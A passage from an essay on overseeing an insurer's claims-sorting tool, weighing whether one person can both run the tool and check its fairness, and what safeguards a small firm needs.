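That protection is weaker if one person does both jobs. Someone who has told the claims director that the tool handles missing photographs fairly has a reason not to count them. She may also choose measures that fit her idea of how the tool works, and so miss any fault that her idea leaves out. In a busy month she will put off learning how the tool works, because the monthly report has a deadline and the learning usually doesn't.

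A separate analyst is harder to justify at a firm with 1,200 claims a year. Its tool sends about five claims a month to investigation, and an analyst couldn't learn much from a change to four or seven. The figures take an hour to compile. A manager can read all five claims herself and will probably learn more from them than from a chart.

One person could reasonably do both jobs there if a few conditions are met. She shouldn't be the person who chose the tool, because she would then be checking her own decision. Somebody else should pick the unusual claims for her yearly test, and this could be a specialist shared by several small insurers, at a cost of perhaps two days' fees each. The tool should only sort claims, and a handler should read each one before the insurer refuses or delays payment. She also needs a deputy, even if it is the managing director, because otherwise nobody at the firm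 would understand the tool if she resigned.
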